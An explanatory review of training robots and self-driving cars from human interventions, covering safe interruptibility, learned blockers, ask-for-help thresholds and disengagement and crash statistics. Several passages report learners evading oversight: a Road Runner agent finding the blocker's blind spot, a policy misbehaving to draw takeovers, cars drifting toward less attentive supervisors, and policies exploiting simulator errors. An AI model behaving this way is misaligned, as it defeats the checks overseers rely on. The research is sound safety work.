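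Helping too much can still skew the training. Luo and colleagues warn that frequent, long interventions that end in success inflate the value estimates. If a person finishes the job whenever the arm gets stuck, the arm's clumsy start gets a high value because success followed it. They found that short, specific corrections worked better, with the robot exploring on its own in between.

#### Physical Intelligence's robot model

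In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe how Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, applied a related idea to a much larger model. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step except the last, where it is 0 for a success and a large negative number for a failure. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come from the current situation, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.

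The developers then calculate the advantage of each action, which measures whether it helped:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + prediction after N steps − prediction now

Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take 300 more steps. Fifty steps later, the robot has dropped a sleeve and the prediction is 400. The advantage is −50 − 400 + 300 = −150, so the action set the robot back 150 steps, or three seconds for this robot. The developers label each action positive or negative by comparing its advantage with a threshold. They train the model on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input, and set the label to positive when the robot is running.

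Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the second network predicts. The robot's actions before a correction get no special treatment, so the network has to detect that they were making things worse. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that labeling every correction positive makes sense only if people always correct well. They add that interventions disrupt the task, vary in quality, and can't teach subtle improvements such as working faster. In their view, interventions mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot out of situations it would not escape by itself.

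On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the trained robot completed more than twice as many jobs per hour, and its failure rate fell by about half. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These gains came from both the robot's own practice and the corrections, so they don't show how much the interventions contributed.

### Practicing the scenes where people stepped in

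A developer can also use a takeover just to find a scene worth practicing. Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the policy try thousands of responses. The reward depends on the simulated outcome, such as a collision, not on the person's intervention.

DRARL, the system Zhou and colleagues tested on robotaxi takeovers, works this way and also generates new scenes that resemble the recorded ones. World Engine, a 2026 system, searches a fleet's logs for dangerous scenes and creates versions in which the surrounding traffic behaves differently. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers report better driving in on-road tests after this training, which is stronger evidence than simulator results.

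Ren and colleagues object that such methods make little direct use of what the human driver did, and that improvements in a simulator may not carry over to a real car. Some simulators are neural networks trained to predict what happens next. Gao and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit such a network's errors to earn rewards it would not earn in reality. For example, if simulated pedestrians always jump back at the last moment, a policy that never brakes for them gets a perfect score. Engineers can limit the problem by testing the new policy in a different simulator and then with a safety driver.

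Takeovers also reveal only the dangers that somebody noticed. If a safety driver and the software both overlook a cyclist and nothing happens, the scene never reaches the simulator.

### Driving better, or driving somewhere else

A policy that loses reward whenever a person steps in can earn more by making fewer mistakes or by going where people step in less. Suppose a car can choose between two roads. A completed trip on road A earns a reward of 1, but a safety driver stops the car on half of all trips there, and a stopped trip earns nothing. On road B, nobody stops the car, and every trip earns 0.8.

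| How the learner treats a stop | Value of road A | Value of road B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Counts the lost pay | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Counts the lost pay and subtracts 1 | 0 | 0.8 | B |
| Counts only a penalty of 1, as in RLIF | −0.5 | 0 | B |

If the learner counts the lost pay, road A becomes the better choice again once the driver stops fewer than one trip in five. A car that can learn to drive road A properly may reach that rate. But switching roads takes a single decision, while learning to handle a hard junction may take thousands of attempts, so the learner may abandon road A before its driving improves.

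Leaving road A for road B could be sensible if A is dangerous, but it is harmful if B merely has less attentive watchers. Suppose the car makes a serious mistake on 2% of trips on either road, and watchers catch 90% of the mistakes on A and 30% on B. They step in on 1.8% of trips on A and 0.6% on B, so a penalty for interventions favors B. But the car makes an uncorrected mistake on 1.4% of trips on B, seven times the rate on A.

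The experiments above include no report of a machine learning to avoid its supervisors, but the machines had little opportunity to do so. Kendall's car drove on one road, and the robot arms worked within reach of their supervisors. Peng and colleagues ran into the opposite problem. In an early experiment, they gave a reward of +1 for every step on which a person was in control. They could not give the policy's rejected action a matching −1, because the machine never carried it out and nobody knew what would have followed. The policy learned to misbehave constantly so that people would keep taking over.

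### Making a learner indifferent to stops

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how a machine could keep learning its task without learning to avoid or seek interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. A robot that counts the lost reward learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes from outside.

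Their solution starts with how the learner represents an interruption. Instead of treating it as something that happens in the world, they treat it as a temporary change in the machine's own behavior, as if the robot had chosen to stop. At any moment,

chance of an action = θI × (its chance under the stop rule) + (1 − θI) × (its chance under the learned policy)

Here the symbol I describes when a stop should begin, and θ limits the probability that the machine obeys. A learner is safely interruptible if, in the long run, its own policy becomes as good as it would be with no further interruptions, even as θ approaches 1. The machine still stops when a person wants it to, but the stops don't affect its value estimates.

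#### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Two standard algorithms differ in one term. Both move the value of the latest action toward a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × Q(next situation, best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(next situation, next action actually taken)

The effect appears if we add a point halfway along road A where the car can either continue, for a reward of 1, or stop, for a reward of 0. The safety driver forces it to stop on half of the trips. We ignore discounting and assume the car would always continue if left alone.

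When Q-learning updates the value of choosing road A, it uses the value of the best action available halfway, which is to continue. The target is 1 on every trip, including those the driver stopped, so the car still prefers A to B. Sarsa uses the value of the action that took place. Its target is 1 on half of the trips and 0 on the others, which averages 0.5, so the car switches to B.

Sarsa needs only a small change. Its update can use an action sampled from the learned policy at that point instead of the forced action. In the example, that action is to continue, so the average returns to 1.

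#### What the proof requires

Orseau and Armstrong prove the result for Q-learning under strict conditions. The world must have a finite number of situations, and the machine must be able to get from any of them to any other, which it can't do after a fatal crash. The machine must also try every action in every situation again and again, which is impossible if a stop always prevents one of those actions.

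For this reason, the proof allows the machine to ignore some stop commands early on. In one suitable schedule, it obeys with probability 1 − 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation, so it has a one in ten chance of ignoring a command on the hundredth visit and a one in a hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. No company could accept that on a public road, although it could run this part of the training in a simulator. The proof also applies to a table with a separate value for each situation and action, whereas a car's neural network has to generalize between them.

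How engineers log a stop matters as much as which algorithm they use. If the log for road A records that the car chose to continue and the trip then ended with no reward, Q-learning will value continuing at 0.5, and the car will take road B after all. Kendall and colleagues used a close relative of Q-learning, and their car learned from the stops because each one ended the attempt. RLIF also trains on interventions, by including them in the reward. Q-learning therefore doesn't make a system safely interruptible if its developers also penalize stops.

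### When a stop should count

The case for ignoring stops is strongest when their cause has nothing to do with how the machine behaved, as with the warehouse robot stopped because of rain. Similarly, a safety driver may stop a car because a colleague's shift is ending or another driver wants to use the test road. Penalizing the car for these stops would teach it to avoid the places where they happened, which its developers never intended. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the developers have already written a correct reward for the task, in which case the machine has nothing to learn from the stops.

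Developers of self-driving cars rarely have such a reward, so a stop may be the only sign that the car was about to do something dangerous. Suppose each stopped trip on road A would have ended in a crash with a reward of −10. The true value of driving A without a supervisor is half of 1 plus half of −10, or −4.5. A learner that ignores the stops still estimates it at 1, because the safety driver prevented every crash that would have lowered the estimate. Better supervision makes this overestimate worse, because fewer of the car's mistakes appear in the data as crashes.

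Kendall and colleagues gave the safety driver an "undo" command for attempts that ended for a reason other than bad driving. It deleted the attempt and restored the policy to its earlier state. This works well when the cause is unrelated to the driving, because the remaining trips are still a fair sample. But if a driver also undoes stops that prevented real mistakes, only the successful trips remain. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes can bias what a machine learns.

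A developer therefore needs to know why each person stepped in, and can start with the categories in a takeover log. A necessary takeover should count against the policy, but a navigation takeover should not. The developer can check this with counterfactual simulation, penalizing the policy for a predicted collision instead of for the stop. The penalty then doesn't depend on whether the watcher was attentive or looking at a phone, at least in scenes that are simulated.

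It may also help to let interventions change how the car brakes and steers, but leave them out of the reward for choosing a route. If one road causes many stops, engineers could then decide whether to close it to the cars or fix the driving there. Some cars would still have an incentive to avoid interventions, because they also decide when to involve a person. If a remote agent's answer counts as an intervention and lowers the reward, the policy can raise its total by skipping questions, including the ones it most needs to ask.

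## Teaching the machine when to stop or ask for help

Many researchers use a second model, instead of the policy itself, to decide when to ask for help. This model checks what the policy is doing and either blocks it or calls a person. Developers can train it on records of what human supervisors stopped and what they allowed. If it works well, people no longer have to watch constantly and can respond only when called.

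### A blocker trained on a person's decisions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on three Atari games. They wanted a program to learn each game by reinforcement learning without a single catastrophe, which they defined as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

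For about four and a half hours, a person watched the learner play a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty. The computer stored each situation, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the person's decisions. This network, called the blocker, replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. The researchers set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if that meant sometimes blocking a harmless action.

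In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker prevented every catastrophe and the learners still played well. The Pong blocker even stopped a learner that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, which was harder, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames without oversight to one in every 10,000 with it.

An earlier Road Runner blocker had failed much more badly. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level and collects more points there, so the learner could score more by getting past the blocker. After 16 million frames, it learned to do so by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the Coyote. The blocker presumably missed this because that position looks unlike the rest of the game. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut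 the death rate by a factor of 20. A separate blocker therefore doesn't remove the incentive to avoid supervision, because a policy that is still learning can find whatever the blocker overlooks.

The blocker also had to stay on, because the learners never completely stopped causing catastrophes when the researchers kept the penalties but stopped blocking. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting. Even after a learner had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

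#### How many hours of watching it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, a human had to watch for 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The learner was a beginner and attempted a catastrophe every 166 observations. A learner that already avoided the forbidden zone would attempt one about every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of nonstop watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, a learner may reach some rooms with ledges only after 100 million frames, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would have to watch for at least a year.

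Developers who want to train a blocker should therefore collect human decisions early, while the machine still makes many mistakes, or in a simulator set up to cause mistakes. The method also works better for dangers that can be avoided at the last moment, as a player could avoid all three catastrophes. It is less suited to a truck entering a bend too fast, because a person who waits for the skid reacts too late.

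Other researchers have used the same idea but had the system respond differently. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes work by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier trained with human help detects unsafe situations and hands control to a safe policy learned from demonstrations. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), a second model predicts when a driving model is about to fail and alerts the driver. The researchers found that predicting failure was easier than predicting the right driving decision. This is encouraging because a warning model would be of little use if it had to drive better than the model it checks.

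### Disagreement, novelty and risk

A blocker needs examples of trouble, but some warning signs, such as disagreement among several models, don't. Developers train a handful of policies on different random samples of the same data, and the policies tend to agree in situations that the data cover well. Suppose five of them propose steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees on an ordinary bend, and −8, −3, 2, 7 and 12 degrees at a flooded junction. The average is 2 degrees both times, but the variance is 0.4 on the bend and 50 at the junction.

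*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) uses this variance to measure how novel a situation is. It also measures risk, because a familiar situation can still be difficult, such as when a robot arm has to thread a ring over a peg. Another network estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task from its current position, and the risk is one minus that chance. The robot calls a person if either the novelty or the risk is too high.

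The supervisor chooses a target rate of calls for help, for example 1% of all time steps, and the software sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of past situations exceeded. With two triggers, the total can approach twice the target. In the ring task, novelty caused a call in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%. The robot takes control back only when its risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to what the person is doing, which keeps control from switching back and forth.

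After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot threaded the ring without help in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 when the person had decided when to step in during training, and in 49 when the researchers removed either the novelty trigger or the risk trigger. But people took more actions with ThriftyDAgger, about 44 per successful training attempt compared with 20 when they chose when to step in, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

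ThriftyDAgger's advantage was clearer when one person supervised several robots. Ten volunteers each looked after three simulated arms and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. The arms completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the next best method in which robots asked for help. The volunteers also matched 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. When they had to watch all three arms and decide for themselves when to help, the arms also completed 5.1 tasks, and the volunteers had no time for the card game.

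### Setting the threshold from past cases

ThriftyDAgger's budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how often it makes a mistake without asking. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's confidence to list plausible answers, starts from an allowed error rate instead. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take their plans from a large language model. The language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options a confidence score.

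Suppose the developer has 99 past cases and will accept an error in 10% of new ones.

1. In each past case, a person marks the right option.
2. The software gives the case a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in that option, so a high score means the model thought the right option unlikely.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general the position is (number of cases + 1) × (1 − error allowance), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9.
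4. In a new case, it keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 minus the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the software keeps options with a confidence of 0.3 or more. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the model might give the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.5 and the metal one 0.4. The software keeps both options, so the robot asks for help. If the only bowl were plastic and the model gave it 0.9, the robot would go ahead.

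The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the right option is still on the list. This works even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. When the researchers swapped in a model with a strong bias toward options D and E, the system still chose the right plan 87% of the time, above its 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

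#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the developer might have collected. For any one set, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. KnowNo's developers used 400 cases and a stricter threshold to be 99% sure of reaching their target. If a task has five steps and each is right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores a whole task by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right option.

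The 90% rate is also an average over situations. If 95% of a car's cases are ordinary and the right option survives in 93% of those, the overall rate can still be 90% even when the right option survives in only a third of the other cases. Those other cases might be the roadworks at night where the developer most wanted a person to help.

The robot also has to see correctly and be able to carry out the plan it chooses. In an office kitchen, KnowNo picked the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. And the person it asks has to answer correctly, which the remote agent in Austin did not do.

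The assumption most likely to fail on the road is that new cases resemble old ones. Suppose a developer calibrates in summer, and in snow the model's confidence in the right option drops so much that 30% of the scores exceed the threshold. The error rate triples, but the calculation doesn't show it. Recalibrating on snowy cases fixes the problem, but somebody first has to notice it and label those cases.

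### Detecting a failure as it begins

Recent work applies the same kind of threshold to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. In *SAFE* (2025), a small detector network uses the model's internal calculations to give a failure score at every moment. *SAFE* trains the detector on recorded attempts labeled only as successes or failures. It then uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during the task, since a score that is normal while the gripper closes may indicate a problem while the arm moves through empty space.

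*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this still works with clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. It used the F1 score, averaged over a range of thresholds. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

| Detector | Real robot, first model | Real robot, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Always raises the alarm | 0.73 | 0.77 |
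| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Under changed conditions, SAFE did worse on both models than an alarm that is always on. The comparison favors the constant alarm, because these scores imply that the robots failed in more than half of their attempts. A constant alarm would be useless on a car that fails once in thousands of miles. Still, SAFE's score of 0.41 with its own calibrated thresholds is a poor reason to remove the human supervisor.

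To address this, SAFECAST adds attempts with distractor objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This improved the detector's score on both models, though on the first model it still scored lower than the constant alarm. The added data prepares the detector only for changes similar to those the developers thought to include.

An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent the failure. A detector can identify every failure correctly and still be too late, for example if it raises the alarm after a cup has hit the floor. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers went through recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went off course, such as by missing the object or getting stuck.

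For navigation in cities, *AURA* (2026) uses triggers that are easier to inspect. The software draws the planned path onto the camera image and calls for a takeover if more than 10% of the path overlaps with walls or other impassable areas. A large vision-language model also judges whether the path follows the person's instructions. In the published test, though, the model compares the path with the correct one, which a vehicle on a real street wouldn't have.

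### What a question costs

A machine that asks for help too often wastes people's time and trains them to ignore its requests, but if it asks too rarely, it can get stuck or make things worse. When a self-driving car doesn't ask for help, police officers or other first responders may have to step in. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents with self-driving cars and finds that many required first responders to contact remote assistance or switch off the automated driving.

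Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, put prices on the two mistakes. A robot has just failed to lift an object and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. The right repair costs 1 unit. A wrong repair costs 10, plus 1 for the right one afterward. A question costs 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, no useful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, then

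cost of acting = 11 − 10p

cost of asking = 6 − 1.5p

| Chance the robot is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Extra cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | 5.4 | 1.6 for a missed request |
| 59% | 5.1 | 5.1 | None |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 for a needless request |
| 95% | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 for a needless request |

The robot should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 59%. If the penalty for asking were only 1 unit, it should ask below 82%, and if the penalty were 10, it should never ask. The right threshold therefore depends on how busy the people are. It depends even more on how bad a wrong action is, and for a car near a pedestrian, a wrong action is far worse than ten retries.

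Simple rules for when to ask for help can work badly. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compared two such rules for a practicing robot arm. A rule based on whether another attempt was feasible used 2.3 seconds of human time per success, while a rule that stopped the arm after two failures in a row used 10.4 seconds. The arm succeeded in 62% of attempts right after a failed placement and 60% overall, so two failures were no sign of a third. The two-failure rule stopped the arm only three times, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the explanation for the difference is plausible.

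A robot can also learn whether help is likely to be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a tunnel-exploring robot on recordings of 134 simulated missions, supplemented with simulated operators. Its network predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened. In tests that included real operators, it sent fewer unnecessary alerts than a rule that responded to a lack of movement or progress, and it helped novices without slowing experts down.

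The reward in that system can favor unnecessary calls for help. A step with progress earns 1 point, while an alert followed by human help and progress earns between 6 and 11, even if the robot would have managed alone. Peng and colleagues' car learned to misbehave when human control earned it points, and a robot that kept learning on the job might similarly learn to call for help it didn't need. Jiang and colleagues trained only on recorded data, which limits this risk.

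### Why a confidently wrong model never asks

All these rules depend on an estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong. Suppose a robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, but it estimates 95%. It then expects an average penalty of 1.5 units for acting and 4.6 for asking, so it always acts, and its actual penalty averages 7.0. Reducing the penalty for asking a question hardly helps. Even if the question itself added only 1 unit, the robot would still expect a higher total penalty for asking than for acting.

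Pathak and Krishna found much the same problem in six open vision-language models. The models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether their diagnoses were right, and they asked questions roughly as often when the penalty for asking was four times as high. Their caution also depended partly on the order of the possible answers. The researchers changed that order for six combinations of model and failure type, and in three of them, moving "cannot be determined" from last to first cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%. These were fairly small models in a simulator. Larger ones may judge their own accuracy better, but a developer should measure that before relying on it.

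The models also lacked the evidence they needed. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple classifier could identify the cause from force readings 99% of the time, but no method that used camera images got above 55%. When given the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause. A robot should therefore check its other sensors before it asks a person for help. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on the model's measured accuracy for each type of failure rather than its stated confidence.

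Disagreement among models can also fail to flag situations missing from the training data. If none of the data show a school bus with its stop arms out, five policies trained on them may all make the same mistake and drive past it.

Conformal calibration handles overconfidence better, but it can miss confident errors that are rarer than the error allowance. If the model is confidently wrong in 15 of the 99 past cases, the 90th smallest score is close to 1, nearly every option stays on the list, and the robot asks for help almost all the time, which is tiresome but safe. If the model is confidently wrong in only five cases, those fit within the 10% allowance and barely move the threshold. In similar new cases, the wrong option may be the only one left on the list, in which case the robot carries it out without asking.

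### Sharing a few people among many robots

When more robots ask for help than there are people to answer, one solution is to add staff and another is to rank the requests. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each moment and sends each free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. The supervisor stays for a minimum time before moving on. All the robots share one policy, which trains on every correction, so helping one robot also improves the others.

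Their best ranking puts robots that are stuck first, then those whose policy is most uncertain, then those most likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, however, supervisors leave the stuck robots idle, because freeing a robot teaches the policy nothing and a robot with little training will soon get stuck again. They spend that time demonstrating the task to the other robots.

The researchers measured the return on human effort,

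return = (people / robots) × total successes / (1 + human time)

In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, their ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With it, the robots completed the most tasks in all three environments, but they also dropped the cube more often in the hardest one, where a robot hand had to turn a cube.

The supervisors in those simulations were trained programs that always acted alike. When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks, the new ranking still came first, but by a small margin. People often chose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes. The policy learned from both, became uncertain which to use, and asked for help it didn't need. The method also assumes that a supervisor understands a new scene instantly, but a remote agent needs several seconds to understand an unfamiliar junction. It also leaves some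 stuck robots waiting while supervisors teach others, which a robotaxi company couldn't allow when a car is stuck in an intersection.

Software can also provide some of the help. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a second model to choose, while a robot arm practices, between the arm's own policy and two kinds of automatic assistance. One steers the arm back to a recorded demonstration, and the other runs a programmed sequence of movements. The second model loses some reward each time it chooses assistance. Over five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, in which a person makes all the corrections. The trained arms also succeeded slightly more often, in 89.67% of attempts compared with 83.67%.

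When the assistance is reliable, the second model may keep choosing it and never run the policy, which can hide how good the policy has become. Lin and colleagues switch the assistance off at regular intervals so that the arm works alone. If the arm keeps up with the demonstration several times in a row, the next unassisted period is longer, and if it strays too far, the next one is shorter. A person can still override the arm throughout, and the 0.77% doesn't include time spent waiting to do so.

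## Measuring whether the human is still needed

A company that wants to remove the human supervisor from its cars has to show that the supervisor no longer prevents anything serious. The most obvious evidence, a drop in how often people step in, depends on the supervisor as well as the car. Serious crashes are also so rare that even millions of miles without one may prove little about how often they would happen.

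### Why fewer interventions can mislead

Suppose a car makes ten serious mistakes every 10,000 miles and its safety driver catches nine of them. A year later the software makes only eight, but the driver has come to trust it and catches only five. Interventions have fallen by 44%, while uncorrected mistakes have risen from one to three.

A company can also lower the count without changing the software, by moving its cars to quieter streets or telling drivers to wait longer before they take over. Sending the cars into a harder district will raise the count, even if the software is improving.

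A takeover also hides what would have followed, so a necessary one and a needless one add equally to the count.

Developers can estimate how many serious mistakes a driver misses by having reviewers check the recordings independently. If reviewers find 30 serious mistakes in a sample of trips and the driver stepped in for 20 of them, the driver catches about two-thirds. Forty necessary interventions across all trips would then suggest about 60 serious mistakes. The estimate will be too low if reviewers and drivers tend to overlook the same things.

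### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, the best-known measure of progress came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Every year, companies with a testing permit told the DMV how many miles their cars had driven themselves and how many times the automation had switched off or a safety driver had taken over, which are both called disengagements. Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise, and noted that the companies questioned the value of the data.

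Waymo's disengagement rate depends heavily on how disengagements are defined, as its Arizona data from the same year show. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 27 disengagements there would have led to contact, and more than 99.9% would not have. That implies at least 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or one every 226 miles, which is more than 50 times the rate Waymo reported in California.

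Most of the gap probably comes from what Waymo counted, though the roads also differed. The Arizona figure includes every disengagement, whereas Waymo understood California's rule to cover only certain safety-relevant ones. The California DMV has since described the rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. Rankings based on the rule mean very little if the regulator and a leading company read it so differently.

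Even a large change within one company is hard to interpret. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. This is not chance, because Nuro recorded 244 disengagements, up from 103, on fewer miles. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have given it harder driving tasks. Regulators say the reports are for transparency and not for ranking companies, according to RV Travel's *Self-driving vehicles log 9 million miles in a year on California roads*.

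The reports also leave out some of the cars people most want to know about. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California for six years in a row (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*), so it has no recent record to compare. And once a company removes the safety driver, nobody is left in the car to disengage the self-driving system.

In April 2026 California approved new rules that replace these reports. The DMV said it made the change because companies had overreported routine deactivations. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automated driving system from driving reliably. They must also report immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Inside Global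 Tech notes that the requirements vary by permit type.

Hard braking and immobilized cars are better things to count because onboard computers can record them whether or not anyone is in the car. Counting system failures still requires judgment. If a car in working order misjudges a cyclist and the driver brakes, the company has to decide whether that was a failure or a precaution, and it has an incentive to call it a precaution.

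### Adding the crashes that takeovers prevented

Waymo's Arizona study was an early attempt to deal with hidden outcomes, because it added the collisions from counterfactual simulation to the real ones.

| Contacts in 6.1 million miles | Real | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Severe enough to set off an airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The real crashes alone give a rate of about 0.5 airbag-level crashes per million miles, and adding the simulated ones raises it to 1.3. Waymo now estimates that human drivers in Phoenix have 1.32 such crashes per million miles, so the car may have been about as safe as a human driver on its own, and much safer only with a safety driver. The comparison is rough, because there were only eight crashes and the human estimate isn't specific to 2019 or to the suburbs where Waymo tested. But someone who counted only the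 real crashes might have removed the safety drivers, because that count leaves out the crashes they were preventing.

In one of the simulated crashes, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The engineers assumed its driver was too drunk or tired to react, so in the simulation it hit the stopped Waymo at 29 mph. Waymo's models gave each road user a single response, which keeps the crash count simple but hides its uncertainty. Reporting a range would be more honest, particularly when a company is judging its own cars.

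### What a record of zero can show

Once the watchers are gone, there are no hidden outcomes, and the company can count what actually happens. The difficulty is then that very little does. Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a crash, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below

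3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one crash more than 95% of the time.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief said in July 2026 that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". If "notable" means that someone was hurt, the upper limit on the robotaxis' rate is 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's estimate of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin. A fleet with twice the human rate would have had about a one in 12 chance of driving the same distance without an injury crash.

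### Tesla's three million miles

Three months later Tesla had a much stronger case. Its first Robotaxi Safety Report covers only miles driven without a safety employee on board, from January 22 to October 18, 2026. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that in 3.11 million miles, Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with airbag deployments and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

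By the rule of three, the injury rate is below 0.96 per million miles, about a third of Tesla's estimate of 2.9 for human drivers. If the robotaxis were only as safe as human drivers, they would have had a one in 9,000 chance of recording zero injuries. The zero for pedestrians, however, is almost no evidence that the robotaxis are better at avoiding them, because human drivers would get the same result 59% of the time.

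The evidence also gets thin as soon as we divide up the miles.

| Driverless miles to October 18 | Miles | Upper limit on injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,110,000 | 0.96 |
| Austin | 2,118,015 | 1.4 |
| At night | 862,000 | 3.5 |
| At rush hour | 575,000 | 5.2 |
| In rain | 113,000 | 27 |
| Miami | 46,262 | 65 |

A robotaxi could be nine times as dangerous as a human driver in the rain and still have this record. It probably isn't that dangerous, but someone deciding whether to run the service in a storm would need other evidence.

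#### What the zeros leave out

Tesla's injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla Mag describes one crash this excludes, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to the hospital. Excluding that crash is reasonable, but the comparison with human drivers is fair only if Tesla filtered their crashes in the same way. *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), a Russian news item, mentions that Tesla's report uses local police and crash-investigation data, but doesn't explain how Tesla selected the cases. Tesla's rate for human drivers, 2.9, is close to Waymo's 3.25 for Austin, which counts every injury crash a car is involved in. Tesla may therefore have compared a narrow count for its own cars with a broad one for people, which makes the comparison risky to rely on.

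But the result holds even under a fairly harsh correction. If human drivers made first contact in only half of their injury crashes, the expected number falls from 9.1 to about 4.6, and the chance of recording zero would still be only 1%. Alternatively, counting the hospital case against Tesla raises the upper limit to 1.5 per million miles, still about half the human estimate.

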